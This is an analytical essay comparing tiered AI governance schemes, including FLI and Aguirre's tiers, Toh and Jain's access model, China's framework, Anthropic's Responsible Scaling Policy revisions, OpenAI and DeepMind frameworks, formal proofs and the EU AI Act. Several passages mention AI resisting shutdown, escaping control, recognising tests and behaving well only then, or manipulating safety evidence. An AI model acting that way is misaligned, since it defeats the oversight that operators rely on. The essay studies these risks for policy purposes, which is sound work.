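| GPT-6.2 Astra | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |

Astra is clearly general, and its unaided attacks on the Zero Energy range show that it is autonomous. Whether its intelligence counts as strong is a little less certain, because the institute doesn't say how broad "a broad range" is, but Astra is far more capable than o3, which passed.

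Before training Astra, OpenAI would have needed a US authority to approve its safety and security plan. But autonomy, generality and intelligence are properties of a finished system, so OpenAI would have had to predict Astra's tier. A company that expected a Tier 2 model and got a Tier 3 one would have broken the rule without knowing it, and the institute doesn't say what should happen in that case.

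To release Astra, OpenAI would need a proof that covered at least four properties:

- **Cybersecurity.** The system is secure against attack.
- **Controllability.** Its operators can control it, and it will never resist being turned off.
- **An off-switch that nobody can remove.** This would presumably have to hold for stolen copies too.
- **Resistance to malicious use.** No criminal can get it to break into a network, for example, however they phrase the request.

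The institute doesn't really expect such a proof for a neural network. The provable code it hopes AI will write would be a different program, which Astra would help write.

OpenAI could also avoid the proof by selling Astra as a chatbot without the ability to act. Astra would then have two strong properties and need only registration and an approved estimate of risk. The institute would probably welcome this, because it wants companies to build controllable tools instead of AGI. But customers can often add the missing autonomy themselves. Even o3 is a doubtful case, because OpenAI used a version of it in Deep research, a product that searches the web for many minutes on its own.

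If Astra's training took more than 10²⁷ operations, none of this would matter, because the institute would ban it outright. Developers rarely publish how many operations they use in training.

At the other end, the counting rule also oddly puts MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and Atari games, in Tier 2 beside o3, because the institute lists it as strong in both generality and intelligence. The practical burden would be small, since it is easy to show that a game-playing program won't cause major harm, but the tier clearly doesn't measure danger on its own.

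### Aguirre's version

A month later, Aguirre (2025) published almost the same table in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre co-founded the institute but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The triggers and training conditions are nearly identical, but developers have to supply different evidence before deployment.

| Tier | Future of Life Institute | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety audits | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
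| 2 | An assessment that bounds the risk | A safety case that bounds the risk, plus independent audits |
| 3 | A formal proof | A safety case that guarantees a bounded risk and meets the required specifications |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include a proof, but can also rely on tests and on safeguards around the system. This makes Tier 3 less like a ban, since a company could at least submit a safety case. But Aguirre also adds alignment with human values to the specifications, and alignment is much harder to define than an off-switch.

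Two small changes of wording also matter. Aguirre counts autonomy as strong if people can "easily" make a system act on its own, so removing Astra's tools would probably not get it out of Tier 3. Tier 4 covers any model that "also" exceeds the compute limits, which may mean that the model must be an AGI too. If so, the huge weather model would be legal.

Aguirre also closes the distillation loophole by adding a large model's training operations to the total for any smaller model trained on its answers. If a developer uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model on the answers of another that took 10²⁷, the smaller model counts as 1.01 × 10²⁷ and is over the limit. The total excludes failed attempts that people discarded.

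The essay adds a liability rule for systems in which all three properties are strong. Developers and operators would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence. A company returns to ordinary liability, which usually depends on fault, if it can show any one of the following:

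- the system is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at its intended tasks;
- the system is narrow;
- the system is passive, so that it can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest changes;
- its compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps;
- it is safe and controllable, by proof or by an analysis that finds negligible risk.

A developer can claim the compute exemption with a credible estimate, but the other exemptions require an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case. This gives companies a financial reason to stay out of Tier 3 that the tiers alone don't provide. The incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

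Aguirre describes how the Tier 4 ban could begin. The US government would ask companies to stop training runs above 10²⁷ operations and urge other countries to do the same, warning them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year it would require companies to register runs above 10²⁵. Any cluster of chips that could perform 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap as training methods improved. The plan's weak point is that it depends on the US going first.

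### A scheme for who gets access

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose varying access by level, because a system that is safe for a hospital to use may be dangerous in a criminal's hands. They want independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, because nobody checks developers who grade themselves, and fixed legal thresholds are slow and coarse.

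| | Tier 1: Learning | Tier 2: Exploration | Tier 3: Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and training | Research and development | Work with the highest stakes, such as defence and aviation |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial | At or near the frontier |
| Access | Anyone, even anonymously | Registered users, on terms that tighten with capability | Vetted organisations |
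| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Not available to download |
| Records | None | Who used it and how | Identity, full logs and origin |
| Control after release | Mostly unnecessary | Monitoring and withdrawal, where access is restricted | Monitoring, slowing down, repairing, withdrawing and retiring |

The argument for the right-hand column is that a developer loses control over a model by publishing its weights. A company can watch for abuse, cut off users and fix flaws when the model runs on its own computers, but not when a copy runs on somebody else's. Other people can also remove the copy's safety training. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. An evaluation of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how modified versions will behave.

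A system's tier depends on four axes:

- **Capability.** Training compute can set a minimum tier. Benchmarks add detail, and tests of dangerous capabilities should largely decide the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy.** The scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
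- **Domain.** Biological design, critical infrastructure, aviation and financial markets call for a higher tier than ordinary uses.
- **Use and safety.** The developer declares what the system is for, and the evaluator checks the declaration and the evidence of safety.

Each axis gives a tier, and the highest one wins:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A developer can't lower a model's tier by declaring a harmless purpose. A model sold for schools still falls in Tier 3 on the capability axis if it could plan a cyberattack. Evidence of safety mainly affects the terms of access within a tier. A model whose safeguards are easy to remove gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence.

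Toh and Jain also state the idea as a limit on access. Let *X* be the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for an anonymous download by anyone. The permitted maximum, *B*, is the widest access at which the expected harm stays within what the regulator will tolerate:

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}.

Here *R* is the expected harm, which depends on capability *C*, autonomy *A*, domain *D* and the strength of control *K*. Wider access weakens control, and demonstrated safety *S* strengthens it. At some maximum capability, *B* falls to zero and nobody should build the system. The formula expresses the trade-off clearly, but nobody can calculate with it yet because *R* and *K* have no units or supporting data.

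The rules for domain and use can put the same system in different tiers. The domain rule places aviation systems in "a higher tier" than ordinary systems of equal capability, which suggests moving up by one. But the use rule places any system for operational use in aviation in Tier 3, whatever its capability. A small model that schedules aircraft maintenance would move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 under the domain rule and to Tier 3 under the use rule.

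Restricting the strongest models also concentrates power in fewer hands, a drawback Toh and Jain accept. They would give vetted researchers and auditors access to Tier 3, which reduces the problem without removing it. They expect leaks and expect some developers to publish their weights regardless, so they aim to make uncontrolled copies of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

### China's five grades

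China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, grades each use of a model by risk, so one model can have several grades. Its publisher, TC260, is the country's main cybersecurity standards committee and works under the internet regulator. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The grade depends on the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

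Neither the Future of Life Institute's scheme nor Toh and Jain's considers how many people use a system. If a single clinic and a national hospital network used the same model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, the setting and the model's intelligence would be the same. But an error could harm far more people in the network, so Toh and Jain would presumably give its use there a higher grade. The institute's rule would put the model in the same tier in both places.

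The grades have no matching controls. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the core of the framework pairs kinds of risk with technical countermeasures. Some of those pairs follow, and the entry on fakes comes from Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

| Risk | Measure |
|---|---|
| AI helps terrorists make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training |
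| AI escapes human control | Keep final decisions with people at critical stages, and install circuit breakers for extreme situations |
| Flaws in an open-source model spread to the systems people build on it | Strengthen assessment of how flaws spread |
| People pass off AI-generated material as real | Label and trace it, and use detection tools on government information and court evidence |

The entries vary widely in quality. Leaving weapons data out of training is a specific instruction that a developer can follow. "Strengthen assessment" is hardly a measure at all, and Sheehan and Singer call the response to open-source risks unsatisfying. This gap is serious because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models.

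Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than thirty other measures that apply at different stages of a system's life. For instance, developers should be able to return to an earlier version and should check outside tools for security flaws before deployment, and operators should keep logs. A separate list for government and industry includes new laws, ethical reviews, secure supply chains, systems for evaluating models and shared databases of risks. International action consists of work through the UN, the G20 and similar bodies.

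Because the framework is organised by risk, it can cover dangers from very different levels of AI in one document. Jiang reports that it includes job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots, as well as the possibility that AI will copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humanity for control. The drawback is that an official who knows a system's grade still doesn't know what to require.

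TC260 began to fill that gap in July 2026 by publishing a draft standard for grading AI applications, which China Briefing describes. A company first classifies an application by its setting, task and capability, then grades it by the likelihood and severity of harm. If the results differ, the strictest level applies, much as in Toh and Jain's rule. The standard would probably be voluntary, but regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has obeyed binding laws. Consultation runs until September 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*.

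The government issued version 3.0, the successor to Framework 2.0, in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps an appendix on grading and adds another on managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface also gives more weight to the top of the scale. It states that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and raises doubts about whether people will be able to predict and control the result.

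### Counting or taking the highest score

Suppose a company builds a program that can only run a regional electricity grid. It balances supply and demand as well as the best human operators and acts without human approval.

The program is in Tier 2 of the Future of Life Institute's scheme because it is strong in autonomy and intelligence but weak in generality. The company has to register it before training and convince the authorities that the risk of major harm, such as a long blackout, is low enough.

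Toh and Jain would put the program in Tier 3, their highest. The capability axis might place it only in Tier 1, since it can't help anyone make a weapon. But it works for long periods with authority to act, and it controls critical infrastructure, either of which would be enough for Tier 3.

The higher tier, Tier 3, doesn't necessarily make the grid safer. It limits the program to vetted organisations and requires logs, which is reasonable protection against sabotage. But a grid operator would pass the vetting, and the program could still cause a blackout while the operator was using it. The institute's Tier 2 addresses that danger directly.

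Other systems show larger differences between the two rules. The placements below are inferences from the published criteria.

| System | Counting strong properties | Taking the highest axis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | Tier 2: two are strong | Top tier: autonomy, domain and use |
| Expert program that designs toxins on request | Tier 1: only intelligence is strong | Top tier: dangerous capability |
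| Robot vacuum cleaner | Tier 1: only autonomy is strong | Top tier: sold for autonomous operation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tier 3: all three are strong | Top tier: capability and autonomy |

Counting properties gives its worst result for the toxin designer. Its developer could train it without telling anyone and would face only an audit before release, the same treatment as AlphaFold. Counting makes sense if the main worry is that an AI will escape control, because a system probably needs all three properties to do that. It works badly for misuse, because the human user supplies the autonomy and a single dangerous skill is enough.

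Using the maximum score works worst for the vacuum cleaner. Toh and Jain put any system "for autonomous operation" in at least Tier 3, so only vetted organisations could have the vacuum cleaner. They surely don't intend this, but when the highest score sets the tier, one badly drawn boundary overrides everything else. Errors also accumulate across axes. If a harmless system had an independent 10% chance of wrongly getting a high score on each of four axes, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

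Averaging the scores reduces the effect of such errors but can hide a danger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own AI agents, rates each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve kinds of risk. An agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 averages 14/12, or about 1.2, which looks harmless. The method therefore also uses the highest score to decide the final tier. A government could adopt a simple version of this compromise by counting the three properties but moving any system with a proven dangerous capability straight to a high tier. This would raise the toxin designer's tier and leave the vacuum cleaner's unchanged.

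### The blank cells

The Future of Life Institute's table sets conditions for training and deployment but none for the period after deployment. It doesn't require companies to monitor a system, report accidents or repeat the tests when users find new ways to run it. It has no international control below Tier 4, so a country could host the training of an AGI under weak rules, and other countries could only refuse to let people use it. The table covers the protection of weights only indirectly, in the security plan for Tier 3.

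Toh and Jain cover the period after release much better but say little about training. Apart from the maximum capability, which comes from a separate report by their foundation, their scheme doesn't limit how a developer builds a system or protects it before anyone has access. They also give no figures for the boundaries between tiers. "At or near the frontier" describes a different set of models every few months, so a model could drop out of Tier 3 because others had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before. They propose an international body that would publish shared standards but have no power to enforce them.

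China's framework does not yet tie its risk grades to specific controls, so a grade of "extremely serious risk" has no fixed consequence. Regulators for each sector are supposed to adapt the grading to their own fields, and China Briefing expects that higher grades could eventually bring stricter filing, assessment or licensing. The international column is also nearly empty. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese institutions and does not prepare for any specific international agreement.

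## Technical controls at each level

The matrix lists the most technical controls for narrow systems and the fewest for superintelligent ones. Developers of narrow systems mostly look for mistakes, while developers of general systems also have to control who uses the system and for what. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has tested a control on one.

### Narrow systems

A narrow system has one job, so a tester can collect typical cases, compare the system's answers with the right ones and count the errors. For the tumour detector, the right answers might come from biopsies. A robustness test changes the conditions, such as by using images from another manufacturer's scanner or from patients who moved during the scan. A detector that works well at the hospital that supplied its training data can do noticeably worse elsewhere.

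Bias is hard to check for when one group of patients is small. Suppose the detector finds 90% of tumours in the larger group but only 42 of 50 (84%) in the smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller group runs from about 71% to 93%, so the detector may be no worse for these patients, or it may miss nearly three in ten of their tumours. With 400 tumours and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to roughly 80% to 88%. The gap would then be clear, because the whole interval is below 90%.

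Human review leaves the final decision to a doctor. This helps only if the doctor has the time and confidence to disagree, and people tend to accept answers from a machine that is usually right. Some hospitals could reduce this problem by having the doctor read the scan before seeing the machine's answer.

All of these controls are designed for users who want a correct answer. A program that designs toxins would pass an accuracy test, and greater accuracy would make it more dangerous. Even though it is narrow, it needs the access controls and protections against theft that developers use for general systems.

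### General systems

A general model has no fixed list of tasks to test, and some of its users want harmful answers. Developers therefore put several safeguards between a request and the harm it could cause.

The first control is refusal training. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, and also trains it on harmless requests that look similar so that it doesn't refuse too much. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But the refusals are part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them, so refusal training protects only copies that the developer controls.

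Misuse classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers. In October 2024, Anthropic described a planned system with four layers. Access controls match the safeguards to the users. Classifiers check each request, and each answer as the model writes it. Slower monitoring checks for misuse the classifiers missed, using a model that takes little compute to flag conversations for a stronger one to examine. A response team fixes weaknesses as people find them. If three layers each missed 10% of harmful requests independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. The true figure would be higher because the misses overlap, since a request that is hard for one classifier to recognise is often hard for the next.

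Staged access lets some users do more with a model than others. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that a classifier would block for the public, so Anthropic planned to vet such partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their work. This vetting compensates for filtering their answers less strictly. A developer can also release a model to a small group first and widen access later.

To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to remove employees' permanent access to them. Employees would get only temporary access, which would require a reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key. The plan also included fake weights to detect intruders who tried to access them.

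AI companies now monitor their models as well as their users, because the models work as agents inside the companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers isolated environments for training and testing, classifiers that block a model's actions, and reviews of code changes. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

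### AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first company policy to tie safeguards like these to levels of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

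Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before any of its models reached ASL-3.

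The levels mattered because a model that reached a threshold required matching safeguards, and Anthropic originally promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for that level. Mowshowitz quotes this promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, redefined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe only safeguards, rather than both models and safeguards. Particular dangerous capabilities now triggered these safeguards, so a model could need ASL-3 protection because of its weapons-related capabilities alone. The ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It admitted that it had finished one round three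 days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.

This version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. Anthropic, which created the best-known set of levels, explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

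Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of its policy had dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through failed safeguards than through theft. That is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can rewrite a requirement just before it has to meet it. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy, complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

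### Version 3.0 and what remains of the levels

By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed a capability threshold. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy that contained the threshold.

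Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do, and commits Anthropic only to the first.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
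|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
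| AI has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the AI will not do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research, starting with AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, improve its own attacks on its safeguards, and get an outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

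RAND is an American research institute, and Level 4 on its security scale is meant to stop states from stealing the weights.

Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to name its existing protections, but it no longer defines levels for future models. It found that listing their controls in advance was "overly rigid", and now prefers to state what a developer should have to show and which attackers the argument should cover. The policy is still a matrix, but its rows are now separate dangers instead of successive levels, so a model could cross the fourth threshold without crossing the second.

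The policy also no longer requires a pause when a safeguard is missing. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is a much weaker assurance. Anthropic makes two firmer promises, but both depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads with a model that crosses the fourth threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument for safety. If all its competitors at that level already have such arguments, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

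### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest level of security against theft is not yet possible.

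Williams and Freund report another reason, which is relevant to any scheme of this kind. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. One fix is to remove those consequences. Another is to have somebody else do the measuring, which would keep the rule.

Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas few people will react to a report that calls the risk high but defends the release. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it, partly because Anthropic kept its existing protections and partly because they prefer honesty about constraints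 to a promise that a company won't keep. They also think that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Mowshowitz accepts that the old promises were probably unworkable and credits Anthropic for admitting this in advance, but he objects that people relied on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, and that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can verify more.

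The old policy's exception for reckless competitors only slightly weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, because readers of that policy would still have expected strong safeguards by default. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, whereas under version 3 it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them only if others do the same or it has a clear lead.

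### A threshold crossed in November 2026

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. One way to cross the fourth threshold is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, or two years of progress in one, when automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their product grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress.

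*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the trigger now depends partly on how fast the company is progressing. But a table that sorts systems into rows has no obvious place for a company that has crossed a threshold when none of its released models has.

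Anthropic's models may also have crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent analysis released the same day found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

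Under version 2.2, a threshold of this kind called for stronger security than ASL-3, or a pause. Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic pursue the plans in the table's last row, one of which it had already finished. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers. Its goal was for the system to do this at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined.

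In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November he revealed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused general releases of new advanced models.

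This looks a lot like what was promised in the 2023 rule, except that Anthropic chose it and can end it at any time. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether six weeks counts as extended is debatable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) still calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

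### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept explicit levels in the 2025 editions of their frameworks.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | High: the model makes existing routes to severe harm easier. Critical: it opens new ones | "Critical capability levels", set separately for each danger |
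| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, from High upwards | A safety case for a model that reaches a level |
| Before that | Safeguards during development, at Critical | Protection of the weights, graded on RAND's scale: Level 2 for help with weapons or hacking, up to Level 4 for automated AI research |
| If competitors do less | OpenAI may relax its requirements, if it announces this and overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

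When OpenAI published the 2025 edition, it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt development until it had. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, it named specific measures and paused only the internal work that did not meet them.

Google DeepMind's grading is the most useful of the three for filling in a matrix, because it links each danger to a standard that an outsider could check. But all three companies allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less, so their technical controls are only as dependable as the national and international rules that bind everyone.

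### Superintelligence

Proposals for controlling superintelligence call either for a mathematical guarantee that the system is safe or that nobody build it until someone has shown that it is safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

Controls for superintelligence cannot yet be tested directly because no superintelligence exists. Anthropic warns in its August report that abilities and tendencies can change suddenly as models grow, so results from weaker models may not carry over. A more capable system may also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

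Existing safeguards also depend on recognising harm. A classifier has to tell a dangerous answer from a safe one, and a human reviewer has to understand a plan before approving it. A system that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything could propose a plan whose harm no human reviewer can see. A developer could use another AI as the reviewer, but would have to show that it is trustworthy. Isolating the system avoids some of these problems, but people would still have to act on its answers for it to be useful.

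Some of these problems arise before superintelligence. Anthropic warns that once AI automates research, it might also do much of the work behind a developer's risk assessments. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but a developer can't rely on that if the first failure is a system that nobody can shut down.

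A halt "until safety is shown" still requires someone to decide what would count as showing it, so a halt doesn't solve this problem by itself. A proof is appealing because it covers every case, including those no tester thought of.

### What a proof can cover

The Future of Life Institute's demand for a formal proof before anyone deploys an AGI looked less far-fetched after October 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with another company, Theorem, and Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library first. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years.

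A proof of this kind needs an exact statement of the property, an exact description of the program, and a chain of logic from one to the other that a computer can check. One of the October proofs concerns a library for a family of computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The property is easy to state precisely: the program reads and writes only memory that it is allowed to use. The proof does not cover longer inputs or programs that do several things at once.

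The claim that a system will remain controllable has no mathematical statement that could be proved. Writing one would require defining who the operators are, what counts as an instruction from them, and which of the system's actions amount to resistance. Cutting a power cable is easy to define as resistance, but persuading an operator to postpone a shutdown is much harder, because the proof would need a model of the operator as well as of the system.

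The network itself is also hard to verify. Programmers write ordinary software in parts, each with a purpose, so a proof can deal with them one at a time. Training produces billions of numbers that aren't divided into such parts. A developer could prove that a computer multiplies those numbers correctly, but this would show only that the network runs as trained, with any dangerous tendencies it learned.

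Researchers can prove some things about small networks. For a network *f* that classifies images, they can sometimes show that no small change to a particular image *x* alters the answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest change allowed. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Proof methods can rule out many combinations at once, but exact proofs quickly become impractical as networks grow. Even then, a proof covers only changes of up to ε to one image. A guarantee that an AI system is controllable would have to cover every conversation and action, and their effects on the world.

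The October result is much more relevant to the software around a model. A developer might prove that a server stops running the model when it receives a valid shutdown signal, or that a program outside the isolated environment never accepts commands from inside it. Verified software would also give thieves fewer ways to steal the weights, which would help with the general systems that companies already run. These proofs would depend on the hardware working as described, and they would not cover a copy running somewhere else or an operator who chooses not to send the signal.

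## National controls at each level

A company can choose whether to build an off-switch or protect its model weights unless a law requires it to. But few laws are organised by capability level. The European Union classifies AI mainly by its use and by how much compute its developer used, while three American states use compute and revenue. So far, superintelligence is addressed only in bills that have not become law.

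### The EU's rules for uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses two scales. One grades uses of AI by risk, from minimal risk to those that are banned.

| Use | Examples | Main duties | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use the system | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, running an electricity grid, medical devices | Manage risks, check the data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and pass an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
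| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label its output | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | None | None |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them, largely because the technical standards companies need were not ready. They also agreed to ban AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

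Under the AI Act, a tumour detector is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, and its developer has until August 2028 to comply. Ordinary medical-device law applies in the meantime. A program that runs a regional electricity grid must comply by December 2027.

The AI Act's risk tiers fail to cover a narrow program that designs toxins on request. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes policing, education and border control, but not biological design, so the program would probably count as minimal risk. Criminal law forbids making the toxin, but the Act would not require the developer to test the program or check who was using it.

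### The EU's rules for models

The second ladder applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The Act defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

| Model | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Wide range of tasks; the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough test | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data |
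| General-purpose with systemic risk | The law presumes this above 10²⁵ operations | All of the above, plus test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

Both sets of duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

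The Act uses training compute, which is a poor measure of what a model can do, only to decide who bears the burden of proof. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has to notify the Commission, and can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on evidence such as its test results or number of business users. A weather model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations would fall outside both rows because it isn't general-purpose, but the Future of Life Institute's limit, which is set at that level, would ban it.

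Both ladders can apply to a single product. If a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI already has to test the model for systemic risks. From December 2027, the software company will have to check that the tool treats applicants properly.

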